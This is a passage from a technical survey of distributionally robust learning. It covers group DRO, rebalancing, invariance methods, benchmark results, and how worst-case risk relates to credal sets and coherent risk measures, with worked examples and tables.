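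For convex losses, training with some fixed set of group weights has the group DRO solution among its minimisers, but finding those weights means solving the DRO problem first. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

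### The original tests and the role of regularisation

The 2019 experiments used three datasets, each with a misleading cue, and each combination of label and cue formed a group. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear in front of water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Negations such as "never" are more common in contradictions, so a model that relies on them makes mistakes when a sentence containing one does follow from the other.

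With standard settings, the networks fitted almost every training case, which left little for group DRO to improve, because a model with zero loss on all training cases is optimal for both ERM and group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on new CelebA images was 41.1% for both methods, and on MultiNLI it was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for group DRO. Under these settings, group DRO helped only on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

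Sagawa and colleagues then made it harder for the networks to fit all the training data. For Waterbirds, they multiplied the usual penalty on large parameters by 10,000. ERM no longer fit the rare group well, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% in training and 21.3% on new images. Group DRO reached 97.5% and 84.6%. On CelebA, with a penalty 1,000 times the usual one, worst-group test accuracy was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO. Stronger penalties did not help on MultiNLI, but stopping training early did, with worst-group test accuracy of 66.0% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

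Small groups still had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's number of training cases and C is a constant the developer tunes. A group with a hundredth as many cases as another gets ten times the addition. The added term has no gradient, so it only changes which group counts as worst. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

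After a wider search over these settings, they reported the following test accuracies, in per cent. "Upweighting" means drawing equally often from every group.

| Dataset | ERM: average / worst group | Upweighting: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
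| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

Most of the gain over ERM on the two image datasets also came from upweighting, which needs no worst-case objective. MultiNLI was the exception.

### Rebalancing and last-layer retraining

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared specialised methods with balancing the classes or groups by discarding or reweighting cases. Balancing matched the best accuracies, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

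*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), which needs group labels only for a small additional dataset. The developer trains a network by ERM, then replaces only the last layer with one fitted to data with equally many cases from each group. This works if the network has learned to recognise both the bird and the background, and only its last layer relies too much on the background.

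Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested why retraining the last layer helps. They varied the ratio of minority to majority cases from 0.05 to 1, separately in the training data and in the data used to retrain the last layer, while holding the amount of data constant. Retraining tended to beat ERM only when the retraining data was better balanced than the training data. The benefit seems to come from balancing the groups, as with upweighting, and not from training in two stages.

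*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects published worst-group accuracies, including results for CivilComments. In this task, a model has to recognise toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| Balanced group sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| DFR | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
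| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

All three methods that use group labels far outperform ERM, and none is best on every dataset. The figures come from different experimental set-ups, so gaps of one or two points mean little. DFR also fits its last layer on validation data, which gives it additional minority examples. When Wang and colleagues fitted the last layer of their own network on balanced training data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8%, compared with 92.5% when they used balanced validation data. On CelebA, whose smallest group is much larger, the difference was under two points.

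Group DRO did better than DFR when minority data were very scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, mostly used 800 training images with eight in each minority group, and group DRO had the higher worst-group accuracy in seven of nine settings. One of the seven was a tissue classification task in which the images' colour cast, which depends on the hospital, matched the label in 98% of the training cases. Worst-group accuracy there was 9.2% for ERM, 23.0% for DFR and 53.9% for group DRO. In another setting, with a watermark on photographs of faces, group DRO reached only 4.8%, less than the uncorrected model's 7.3%. DFR had to reuse images from the original training, and Delzer and Bender write that this probably weakened it. They also applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the misleading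 cue, although it is normally used to train from the start. With only two validation images per minority group, choosing the best version of any model depended partly on chance.

The choice of groups also matters. In the experiments of *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), some ways of dividing the data improved the results of group DRO and resampling, while others lowered worst-group accuracy below the baseline. Adding more groups does not reliably solve this. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that groups shrink with each additional misleading cue. Two classes and five yes-or-no cues already produce 64 groups, and a few images cannot represent the variety within a group, however heavily they are weighted.

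### Mixing data for language models

The training text of a language model also comes from different domains, such as web pages, books and code. DoReMi (Xie et al., 2023) uses group DRO to choose how much text to take from each. It first trains a small reference model, then uses group DRO to train a second small model on its excess loss, which is the amount by which its loss in a domain exceeds the reference model's. Raw losses would put most of the weight on the hardest domain, even if its text is hard for any model to predict. The average group weights from the second run become the domains' shares of the training data for a much larger model.

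Xie and colleagues used models with 280 million parameters to set each domain's share of the training data for a model with 8 billion. The large model's average accuracy on a set of test tasks was 6.5 percentage points higher than with the dataset's default shares. But it has no worst-domain guarantee, because it is trained on the new mixture with ordinary ERM. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) apply group DRO more directly. When they train a model on human preferences, they give more weight to groups of people whose preferences the model fits badly.

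### Invariance methods

Training against mixtures of known domains can favour a misleading cue if the cue is reliable in every one of them. In Colored MNIST, a standard test, the task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes, and random errors in the labels limit a rule based on shape to 75% accuracy. Each digit also has a colour, which matches the label for 90% of the images in one training domain and 80% in the other. A rule based on colour therefore has a worst-case error rate of 20%, compared with 25% for the rule based on shape, so group DRO would choose colour. In the test domain, colour matches the label for only 10% of the images, and the colour rule is wrong 90% of the time.

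Risk extrapolation, which Krueger and colleagues published in 2021, extends the set beyond the mixtures by allowing negative weights. If every weight must be at least −a, the highest weighted risk is

(1 + ma) × (highest domain risk) − a × (sum of the domain risks),

because the worst domain gets all the weight that the others can give up. For a = 1, the colour rule has a value of 3 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the shape rule 3 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.25, so shape now wins. The weights 2 and −1 describe a domain where colour matches the label for 70% of images. Reaching the test domain's 10% takes a = 7. Negative weights can also describe something impossible. Doubling the NIH prevalence of 0.012 and subtracting Mount Sinai's 0.342 gives a negative prevalence.

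The more common version, V-REx, penalises differences in risk between the domains:

average domain risk + β × variance of the domain risks.

The colour rule has an average risk of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025, while the shape rule has 0.25 and 0. Shape wins if β is above 40. For *K* domains, Wang and colleagues prove that

highest domain risk ≤ average domain risk + √( (K − 1) × variance ).

If one domain's risk is *d* above the average, the other risks must together be *d* below it, so the variance is at least d²/(K − 1). This bound covers the known domains and their mixtures. Protection in a domain like the one with reversed colours also depends on assuming that a rule with equal risks in the known domains will have the same risk elsewhere. The assumption fails if labels are noisier in one hospital than in another. Even a sound rule then has unequal risks, and the penalty can favour a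 rule that makes more mistakes in the hospital with clean labels.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for features of the input for which one classifier is best in all domains at once. Colour does not qualify, because the chance of each label given the colour differs between the two training domains. Shape does. Since this condition is hard to check for a neural network, the practical version, IRMv1, minimises

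Σ over domains e of [ R_e(f) + λ × ( derivative of R_e(αf) with respect to α, at α = 1 )² ],

where *f* is the model's output and α a number that multiplies it. If scaling the output up or down would lower the risk in some domain, the model is not optimal there and pays a penalty.

This tests for only one kind of improvement, so a model can pass while still using a misleading cue. Suppose the label, shape and colour are each coded as +1 or −1, and the loss is the squared error. Shape matches the label in 90% of cases in every domain. Colour matches it in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, and is independent of shape given the label. The model 0.625 × shape + 0.331 × colour then has an IRMv1 penalty of practically zero, however often colour matches the label. Its average training risk is 0.27, compared with 0.36 for the best model that uses shape alone, so IRMv1 ranks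 the colour-dependent model higher. In a domain where colour matches the label in only 10% of cases, that model's risk rises to 0.76, while the shape model's stays at 0.36. Kamath and colleagues proved in 2021 that IRMv1 can fail on simple problems of this kind and do worse than ERM.

Having too few domains is a separate problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed, also in 2021, that in a linear model IRM can select misleading features unless there are more training domains than such features. Each domain adds one condition, and with enough misleading features, some combination of them can meet every condition. For nonlinear models, they found that a solution may look almost invariant in training yet behave like ERM in a domain that differs enough from the training domains. IRM therefore gives a developer with data from three hospitals little protection against dozens of differences in equipment.

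In a 2026 experiment on Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues removed the invariance penalty from their own method, and worst-group accuracy fell from 78.9% to 73.0%. After they refitted the last layer on balanced data, worst-group accuracy was 90.3% with the penalty and 90.7% without it, so the penalty gave no further benefit after rebalancing, at least in this test.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, an anonymous ICLR 2026 submission, goes beyond mixtures of the known domains in another way. It assumes that some unlabeled inputs from the new domain are available. Its ambiguity set combines input distributions close to these inputs with mixtures of the known domains' conditional distributions P(y | x). The new inputs can therefore look unlike those from any known domain, as long as some mixture of the known conditional distributions still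 holds.

### DomainBed and the replies

Many papers reported that their methods beat ERM on new domains, but they used different networks, data and tuning. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed to make the comparison fair. It contains seven image datasets, each with several domains, such as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. It trains a model on all domains but one and tests it on the one left out. Every method uses the same network and gets the same number of random tries at choosing its settings. In these tests, no method beat ERM by more than about one percentage point on average, and group DRO and IRM did not beat it at all.

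Part of the explanation is how developers choose the final model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways: testing on held-out cases from the training domains, leaving out one training domain at a time, and testing on cases from the test domain. The third gives developers an advantage they would not have in a new hospital. A method that works only with the right penalty strength is of little use if developers cannot find that strength using the training domains.

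The DomainBed result is consistent with group DRO's success on Waterbirds, where the test images come from the same four groups as the training images. Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the training groups, so it does not apply in DomainBed, where a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons is tested on sketches.

Ye and colleagues later questioned whether one average over such different datasets is informative. Their benchmark, OoD-Bench, separates datasets where the new domain brings unfamiliar kinds of input from datasets where a cue's relation to the label changes. Methods that did well on one kind of shift had weaknesses on the other. Cha and colleagues (2021) instead tried to improve ERM itself by averaging a network's parameters over many training steps. They obtained clear gains over plain ERM on five of the DomainBed datasets, without a worst-case objective.

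Benchmarks with realistic shifts gave similar results. Koh and colleagues reported that accuracy on the WILDS datasets dropped substantially outside the training distribution and that existing robust methods did not close the gap. Delzer and Bender cite five benchmark studies from 2021 to 2024, including DomainBed and WILDS. The results of these studies were often mixed, and ERM sometimes matched or outperformed the specialised methods. The evidence for group DRO and rebalancing is therefore much stronger for changes in the shares of known groups than for new domains.

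### New domains and unlabelled groups

If the loss lies between 0 and *B*, the risk in a new domain is at most the highest group risk plus *B*ρ, where ρ is the total variation distance from the new distribution to the nearest mixture of groups. This bound may be worthless for X-rays from a new hospital, because ρ can be close to 1, like the distance between NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Placing a contamination set around each group extends the protection a little beyond the mixtures. Quantile risk minimisation treats domains as random draws and aims for low risk on most of them. Neither method rules out a high risk at a particular new hospital.

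A labelled group can also have low risk while a smaller group within it has high risk. If the model is wrong for 5% of a group, it may be wrong for half of a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the group. Relabelling the data by that subgroup would reveal the problem, but someone has to suspect it first.

CVaR and chi-squared sets include such subgroups without needing group labels. Their benefit was small in tests on five tabular datasets in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026). Averaged over the datasets, a network trained by ERM had a mean score of 72.1 and a worst score of 44.7. Chi-squared DRO changed these to 70.0 and 47.8, and CVaR to 69.1 and 45.6. With a KL set, both scores fell, to 69.0 and 43.2. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, had a worst score of 46.0 without any robust objective, better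 than CVaR or KL.

Wang and colleagues instead infer groups from how clearly the network assigns each training case to its correct class. They split the cases at the median of this measure and treat the two halves as domains. On Waterbirds, birds on the unusual background made up 68% of the half assigned less clearly and 1% of the other half. Their guarantee for the real groups still contains the term Bρ, where ρ now measures how far each real group lies from the nearest inferred one. They do not estimate ρ. The method also uses group labels in the validation data to fit its last layer and to choose the final model.

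## Worst-case risk and upper expectation as the same calculation

Group DRO trains against all mixtures of the known groups. These mixtures form a credal set, so the highest risk over them is also an upper expectation. The same holds whenever an ambiguity set and a credal set coincide, because for a fixed model with loss ℓ both terms stand for

sup over Q in the set of E_Q[ℓ].

Chen and colleagues use this identity to take sets from the theory of imprecise probability and train models against them.

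### Convex hulls

Unlike a credal set, an ambiguity set need not be convex, but this difference does not affect the worst-case risk. Risk is linear in the distribution, so adding all mixtures of the distributions in a set leaves its highest risk unchanged, as with the groups in group DRO.

For example, suppose a model has a loss of 0 on one kind of case, 1 on a second and 4 on a third. In domain A the three kinds have probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so the model's risk is 0.35. In domain B the probabilities are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, so the risk is 0.85. The worst-case risk is 0.85 whether the set contains only the two domains or all their mixtures.

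Other criteria may depend on whether the set of distributions includes mixtures. If a model's loss is 0 on every case in one hospital and 1 on every case in another, the variance of its loss is 0 in each hospital but 0.25 in an equal mixture of the two. A developer who wants to limit worst-case variance therefore has to decide whether to include mixtures in the set.

*Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) restates the result that, for finitely many outcomes, a credal set's upper and lower expectations determine it uniquely. Two ambiguity sets therefore give the same worst-case risk for every loss exactly when they have the same closed convex hull.

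The upper and lower probabilities of events carry less information than the set of distributions itself. Suppose a second model has losses of 1, 0 and 2 on the three kinds of case. Its risk is 0.9 in domain A, in domain B and in every mixture. But the highest and lowest probabilities of each event are also consistent with the distribution (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), under which the risk is 1.0. Caprio (2024) points out in *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* that the convex hull of finitely many distributions can be smaller than the set of all distributions that respect its event probabilities. A bound from event probabilities alone is valid but may be loose.

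### Coherent risk measures

Financial mathematicians reached the same calculation by asking how a bank should measure the risk of its holdings. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, call a measure coherent if it has four properties. For a measure ρ and losses *X* and *Y*, these are:

- monotonicity: if *X* is at most *Y* in every case, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y);
- translation: ρ(X + a) = ρ(X) + a for every constant *a*;
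- positive homogeneity: ρ(bX) = bρ(X) for every *b* ≥ 0;
- subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The worst-case expectation over a fixed set has all four properties. The expectation under any single distribution has them too, and the last one holds with equality. Taking the maximum turns this equality into an inequality, because the distribution that is worst for *X* need not be worst for *Y*.

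Conversely, with finitely many kinds of case, every coherent measure ρ is the worst-case expectation over some credal set, namely the set of all distributions *Q* with E_Q[X] ≤ ρ(X) for every *X*. With infinitely many kinds, this result needs a further technical condition. Föllmer and Schied accordingly write in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* that a coherent measure typically arises from a family of probability measures through the expected loss.

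Value at risk, a common measure of risk, is not the upper expectation of any set of distributions, because it violates subadditivity. At the 95% level, it is the smallest amount that losses have at most a 5% chance of exceeding. Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. The value at risk of each loan is 0, but the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, so the value at risk of the pair is 100. CVaR, the average loss over a worst fraction of cases, is coherent.

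Walley's axioms for upper expectations, as restated in *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes* (2020), are subadditivity, positive homogeneity and the requirement that an upper expectation be no higher than the largest possible value of the quantity. Monotonicity follows, because if *X* is at most *Y* in every case, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y) + ρ(X − Y), and the last term cannot be positive. A similar step gives the translation property, so for bounded losses Walley's axioms and those of Artzner and colleagues describe the same functions. Fröhlich and Williamson (2022), in *Risk Measures and Upper Probabilities*, build on this equivalence to bring both theories into machine learning.

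The reasons for using a set still differ. Fröhlich and Williamson illustrate this with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability of red explains both preferences, but upper expectations do. If losing the bet counts as a loss of 1 and the set contains every possible mixture, a bet on either colour has an upper expected loss of 1 for the second urn, compared with 0.5 for the first.

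Here the problem itself includes uncertainty about the probabilities. A developer who puts a set of distributions around the training data adds that uncertainty deliberately, because a finite sample differs from the distribution it was drawn from. Fröhlich and Williamson call this added uncertainty "hallucinated ambiguity".

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses separate parameters for two purposes that a single set can blur together. A set of reweighted training data can represent aversion to rare, severe losses even when the distribution is certain, while a credal set of models represents ignorance about which distribution is right. In the example, a developer could compute CVaR over the worst 90% of cases in each domain, which gives 0.39 for A and 0.94 for B, and take the higher value. The result is still an upper expectation, over all distributions obtainable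 by trimming A or B, but the developer can now change the attitude to severe losses without changing the list of domains.

### Adding, trimming and total variation

Robust methods often start from one reference distribution *P*. In this example, *P* is the average of domains A and B, so the three kinds of case have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first model's mean loss is 0.6. Three closely related sets around *P* are each defined using a fraction *c*, here 0.1.

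A contamination set adds arbitrary cases. Each member is (1 − c)P + cR, and its risk is (1 − c) times the mean loss under *P* plus *c* times the mean loss under *R*. The choice of *R* affects only the second part, which is highest when *R* puts all its weight on the cases with the maximum loss:

adding: (1 − c) × mean loss + c × maximum loss = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.94.

A trimming set reverses the roles of the two distributions. It contains every *Q* for which P = (1 − c)Q + cR for some *R*, so each member results from deleting a fraction *c* of *P* and rescaling the rest. The worst choice is to delete the lowest losses, which gives the CVaR of the worst fraction 1 − *c*. In the example, the deleted cases have a loss of 0:

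trimming: CVaR_{1−c} = (0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)/0.9 = 0.667.

These two sets suit different problems. If a tenth of deployment cases are of an unfamiliar type and the rest follow *P*, the deployment distribution belongs to the contamination set. If a tenth of the training data are corrupt and the deployment cases are clean, the deployment distribution belongs to the trimming set.

A total variation ball contains every distribution within distance *c* of *P*. For any such *Q*, there are distributions *S*, R₁ and R₂ with

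P = (1 − c)S + cR₁ and Q = (1 − c)S + cR₂.

To get from *P* to *Q*, one can therefore trim away R₁ and add R₂ in its place. The worst case trims the lowest losses and adds the highest:

total variation: (1 − c) × CVaR_{1−c} + c × maximum loss = 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.0.

Kuhn and colleagues give this formula in their survey, and Chen and colleagues prove it again using the decomposition above. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives a simpler form for small radii, in which the worst distribution moves weight from the lowest loss to the highest. In the example, this adds 0.1 × (4 − 0) to the mean of 0.6 and again gives 1.0.

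| Set | Worst-case probabilities of losses 0, 1 and 4 | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| *P* alone | 0.700, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Trimming | 0.667, 0.222, 0.111 | 0.667 |
| Mixtures of A and B | 0.600, 0.250, 0.150 | 0.850 |
| Adding | 0.630, 0.180, 0.190 | 0.940 |
| Total variation | 0.600, 0.200, 0.200 | 1.000 |

At *c* = 0.1, only the total variation ball contains both domains. In a contamination set, no event can lose more than a fraction *c* of its probability. The third kind of case is half as probable in domain A as under *P*, so the contamination set would need *c* = 0.5 to include domain A, and about 0.14 to include domain B. The contamination value of 0.94 still exceeds the risk in B, but only because of these particular losses. For a model with losses of 0, 1 and 1, the contamination value is 0.37, which is below the risk of 0.40 in domain B.

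For contamination sets, upper probabilities are enough to compute the worst-case risk. In the example, the upper probability of a loss of at least 1 is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37, and the upper probability of a loss of 4 is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19. The first unit of loss contributes 0.37 and the other three contribute 0.19 each, for a total of 0.94. This sum is a Choquet integral, a generalised average for probabilities that need not add up to 1. Chau and colleagues give conditions under which the integral equals the worst-case expectation, and contamination sets meet them. For the mixtures of A and B, the integral can be too high. The second model's risk is 0.9 under every mixture, but the same calculation gives 0.85 + 0.15 = 1.0.

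The values for adding, trimming and total variation depend only on how often each loss occurs under *P*. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) notes that all common coherent risk measures used in applications have this property, called law invariance. The values are also weighted averages of CVaR at different levels, since the mean is the CVaR of all cases and the maximum is the limit of CVaR as the worst fraction shrinks to zero. Such averages are called spectral risk measures, and Fröhlich and Williamson study them as a systematic way to move between indifference to risk and extreme caution.

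Group DRO's value depends on the domain labels, which the other three formulas do not use, so it is not law-invariant with respect to the pooled data. If both domains had the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the pooled losses would have the same distribution as before, but the worst-case risk over mixtures would be 0.6 instead of 0.85.

### When the loss has no upper limit

With an unbounded loss such as squared error, the worst-case risk over a contamination set is infinite for any positive *c*, because the formula includes the maximum loss. If every model has infinite worst-case risk, the objective gives no way to rank them. A total variation ball has the same problem because it contains the contamination set. Trimming avoids this problem because it multiplies the weight of any case by at most 1/(1 − *c*), so for non-negative losses its worst-case risk is at most the mean loss divided by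 1 − *c*.

Walley avoided the difficulty by defining upper expectations only for bounded quantities, but it remains in newer methods. *Conformal-DRO* (2026), which divides the possible outcomes into shells, warns that its robust risk may be infinite if the loss is unbounded on an outer shell.

Chen and colleagues confine the added weight to a region that contains most of the data. They construct the region and the training objective as follows:

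1. The developer splits the training data into two parts and uses the first to fit a score, which measures how unusual a case is. An example is the distance from the mean, scaled by the spread of the data in each direction.
2. The program computes this score for the *m* cases in the second part and sorts the results.
3. It takes the score at position m(1 − γ + r), rounded up, as the threshold. Here γ is the share of the training distribution that may lie outside the region, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and r = √( log(2/δ) / (2m) ).
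4. The region consists of all possible cases with a score up to the threshold.
5. The training program minimises

(1 − c) × mean loss in the region + c × maximum loss in the region.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the region contains at least a fraction 1 − γ of the training distribution. The margin *r* allows for sampling error. With γ = δ = 0.05 and *m* = 3,000, *r* is about 0.025, so the threshold is the 2,925th smallest score instead of the 2,850th. The method needs at least 738 cases in the second part to certify these values of γ and δ, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive for small data sets.

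The mean in step 5 can come from the training data or from a distribution fitted to them. The maximum is over every possible case in the region, including ones absent from the data. If the region is an ellipsoid and the loss is the absolute error of a linear model, this maximum equals the absolute error at the centre plus the threshold times a norm of the coefficients. The whole problem is then a standard convex program.

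The shape of the region determines which shifts the worst case covers. In regression, an ellipsoid around inputs and labels together can build in the relation between them from the training data. Chen and colleagues therefore use separate regions for inputs and labels, which allows P(y | x) to change. A box limits each variable separately, so all variables can take extreme values at once, which can make it too conservative.

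### The certificate

Suppose that a fraction c* of the cases in use comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest from the training distribution. For non-negative losses, Chen and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all models at once with probability at least 1 − δ. In its simplest form it is

risk in use ≤ (1 − c′) × mean loss in the region + c′ × maximum loss in the region + M√s.

The effective fraction c′ combines the contamination that falls inside the region with the mismatch between the reference distribution and the true training distribution. *M* is the root mean square loss in use. The last term covers cases outside the region, whose probability is at most

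s = (1 − c*)γ + c* × (share of the contamination outside the region).

With γ = 0.05, c* = 0.1 and half of the contamination outside, *s* is 0.095 and the last term is 0.31*M*.

A developer can check the share of the training distribution inside the region, but not the complete bound, because the training data do not reveal c*, where the contamination falls, or *M*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result, in the absence of deployment data, as a structural decomposition. *M* is especially problematic because it depends on the losses in use. A developer who knew it would already have a bound, since a mean loss never exceeds the root mean square loss.

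The theorem also requires the mismatch between the reference and training distributions to be below 1. If the data have a continuous distribution, the raw training sample does not meet this condition, because the sample points have probability 0 under the true distribution. A smooth fitted distribution can meet the condition. In practice, the developer chooses *c* by validation, as with the radius of a Wasserstein set.

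### Stock orders with demand surges

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on an inventory problem like Scarf's. A seller orders five products before knowing the demand, and each unsold unit costs 3 and each unit of unmet demand costs 8. Training demand followed a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. In the test data, 0, 10 or 20% of the demand points came from a different distribution with a shifted mean, to imitate surges after a promotion or media coverage. The baselines were three methods with KL sets and a Wasserstein method designed to tolerate outliers.

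With 10 or 20% contamination, the new method had the best trade-off between the mean and the variance of the cost, and the lowest value of the summary measure, half the sum of the mean and the standard deviation. These results come from trying a range of values of *c* on the test distribution, so they show what a good choice can achieve. A seller would have to choose *c* without knowing how common surges will be.

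Without contamination, large values of *c* made the orders too conservative, and the Wasserstein method and one of the KL methods did better. With the best *c*, the new method did about as well as the best baselines. To see how much too much caution can cost, suppose demand for a single product is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the region runs from 20 to 80. The best order is about 56 units, at an expected cost of 37. With *c* = 1 only the maximum cost counts, so the seller orders 64 units, which makes the cost equal at the lowest and highest demand. If no surge comes, the expected cost of that order is 45, almost a quarter more.

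The new method averaged 1.3 seconds over 100 runs, compared with 1.7 to 3.6 seconds for the KL methods and 23.5 seconds for the Wasserstein method. It used half as many simulated demand points as the Bayesian KL methods, which accounts for some of the difference. Chen and colleagues report that its performance was already stable with 50 points.

### House prices in another part of California

In the second test, Chen and colleagues trained linear models to predict Californian house prices on the eastern half of the sample and tested them on the westernmost 20%. They left out the 30% in between so that the training and test sets would not contain neighbouring houses. The mix of coastal and inland homes therefore differs between the two sets. All methods except ridge regression were based on the absolute error, and the new method's settings were chosen by cross-validation across areas within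 the eastern half. The table gives average errors over 100 runs, in units of 10,000 dollars.

| Method | Mean absolute error | 98th percentile of error | Mean of worst 2% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination within a region | 10.7 | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 12.3 | 24.3 | 26.5 |
| ERM | 12.7 | 24.7 | 27.7 |
| CVaR | 13.0 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Ridge regression | 13.2 | 25.2 | 27.7 |

The new method reduced the mean error by 13% relative to Wasserstein DRO and the two measures of large errors by about 10%. Both the average and the tail could improve because the test houses come from a different area. The method's reference was a smooth distribution fitted to the data, so the gain may come partly from the fit and not only from the choice of set. All runs used the same division into east and west, so their small spread is evidence that the result is stable for this shift, but not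 that it would hold for others. Chen and colleagues found similar advantages when they changed the size of the gap between the two areas.

### Toxic comments

The third test combines contamination with group DRO on the CivilComments task. The set contains mixtures of the known groups, restricted to the region, plus a fraction *c* of arbitrary cases from the same region. Its worst-case risk is

(1 − c) × highest group risk in the region + c × maximum loss in the region.

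If domains A and B were the groups and the region contained all three kinds of case, *c* = 0.1 would give 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.165. The first term protects against changes in the groups' shares, and the second protects against changes that the grouping misses. In imprecise probability, this step is called discounting, which means enlarging a credal set because its source may be unreliable.

Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier on fixed features derived from short sequences in the text, so that only the training objectives would differ. They measured accuracy in 16 groups defined by the identity mentioned and the label, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

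| Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO with contamination | 0.828 | 0.516 |
| Group DRO | 0.770 | 0.456 |
| Group DRO, data restricted to the region | 0.768 | 0.453 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 0.798 | 0.247 |
| CVaR | 0.835 | 0.230 |
| ERM | 0.891 | 0.022 |

Removing unusual comments from the training data did not by itself help group DRO, so the improvement must come from the contamination term. The program only approximates the maximum in that term with a smooth function. The term may also work partly as regularisation, which made a large difference to group DRO in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments.

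Even with the new method, the classifier is wrong for almost half of the comments in the worst group, while published results with stronger models reach about 70% accuracy. The test supports adding contamination to group DRO for a simple classifier, but it does not show whether the advantage would remain with a large pretrained network.

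## Building a credal set from several data sets

The credal sets in the last section came from known groups, or from one reference distribution with a chosen amount of contamination. A developer with data from several hospitals can also build a credal set from those data sets. Caprio and colleagues start from *N* training sets, each with its own unknown distribution, and look for a closed convex set that contains the distribution of the next data set. Their error bounds apply only if the set contains that distribution.

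Their main example has three possible outcomes, ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃, each a pair of an input and a label. A statistician has fitted a distribution to each of four training sets:

| Training set | ω₁ | ω₂ | ω₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Caprio and colleagues do not calculate the diameters of the sets they build from these numbers. The diameters, areas and counterexamples below are independent checks, not results from their paper. Total variation distance compares the probabilities of events, so the diameter of a credal set equals the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any event.

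### The hull of the fitted distributions

The simplest way to build a credal set is to take all mixtures of the fitted distributions. Group DRO uses this set, with each training set as a group and a fitted distribution in place of the raw data. In the example, the set is a triangle with the first three distributions as its corners. The fourth is a mixture of the second (weight 1/6) and the third (weight 5/6), so leaving it out doesn't change the set.

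The diameter of such a hull is the largest distance between two of the fitted distributions. Here it is 0.7, because the probability of ω₂ ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Caprio and colleagues also use hulls of three normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in their simulations. The diameter is almost 1 when the means are −5, 0 and 5, and 0.08 when they are −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

### The hull of contaminated distributions

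The fitted distributions may be slightly wrong, for instance if the statistician assumed a normal distribution but the data have heavier tails. Caprio and colleagues therefore replace each fitted distribution L_i with its contamination set of fraction ε_i and take the convex hull of these sets. In the example, the fractions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.25.

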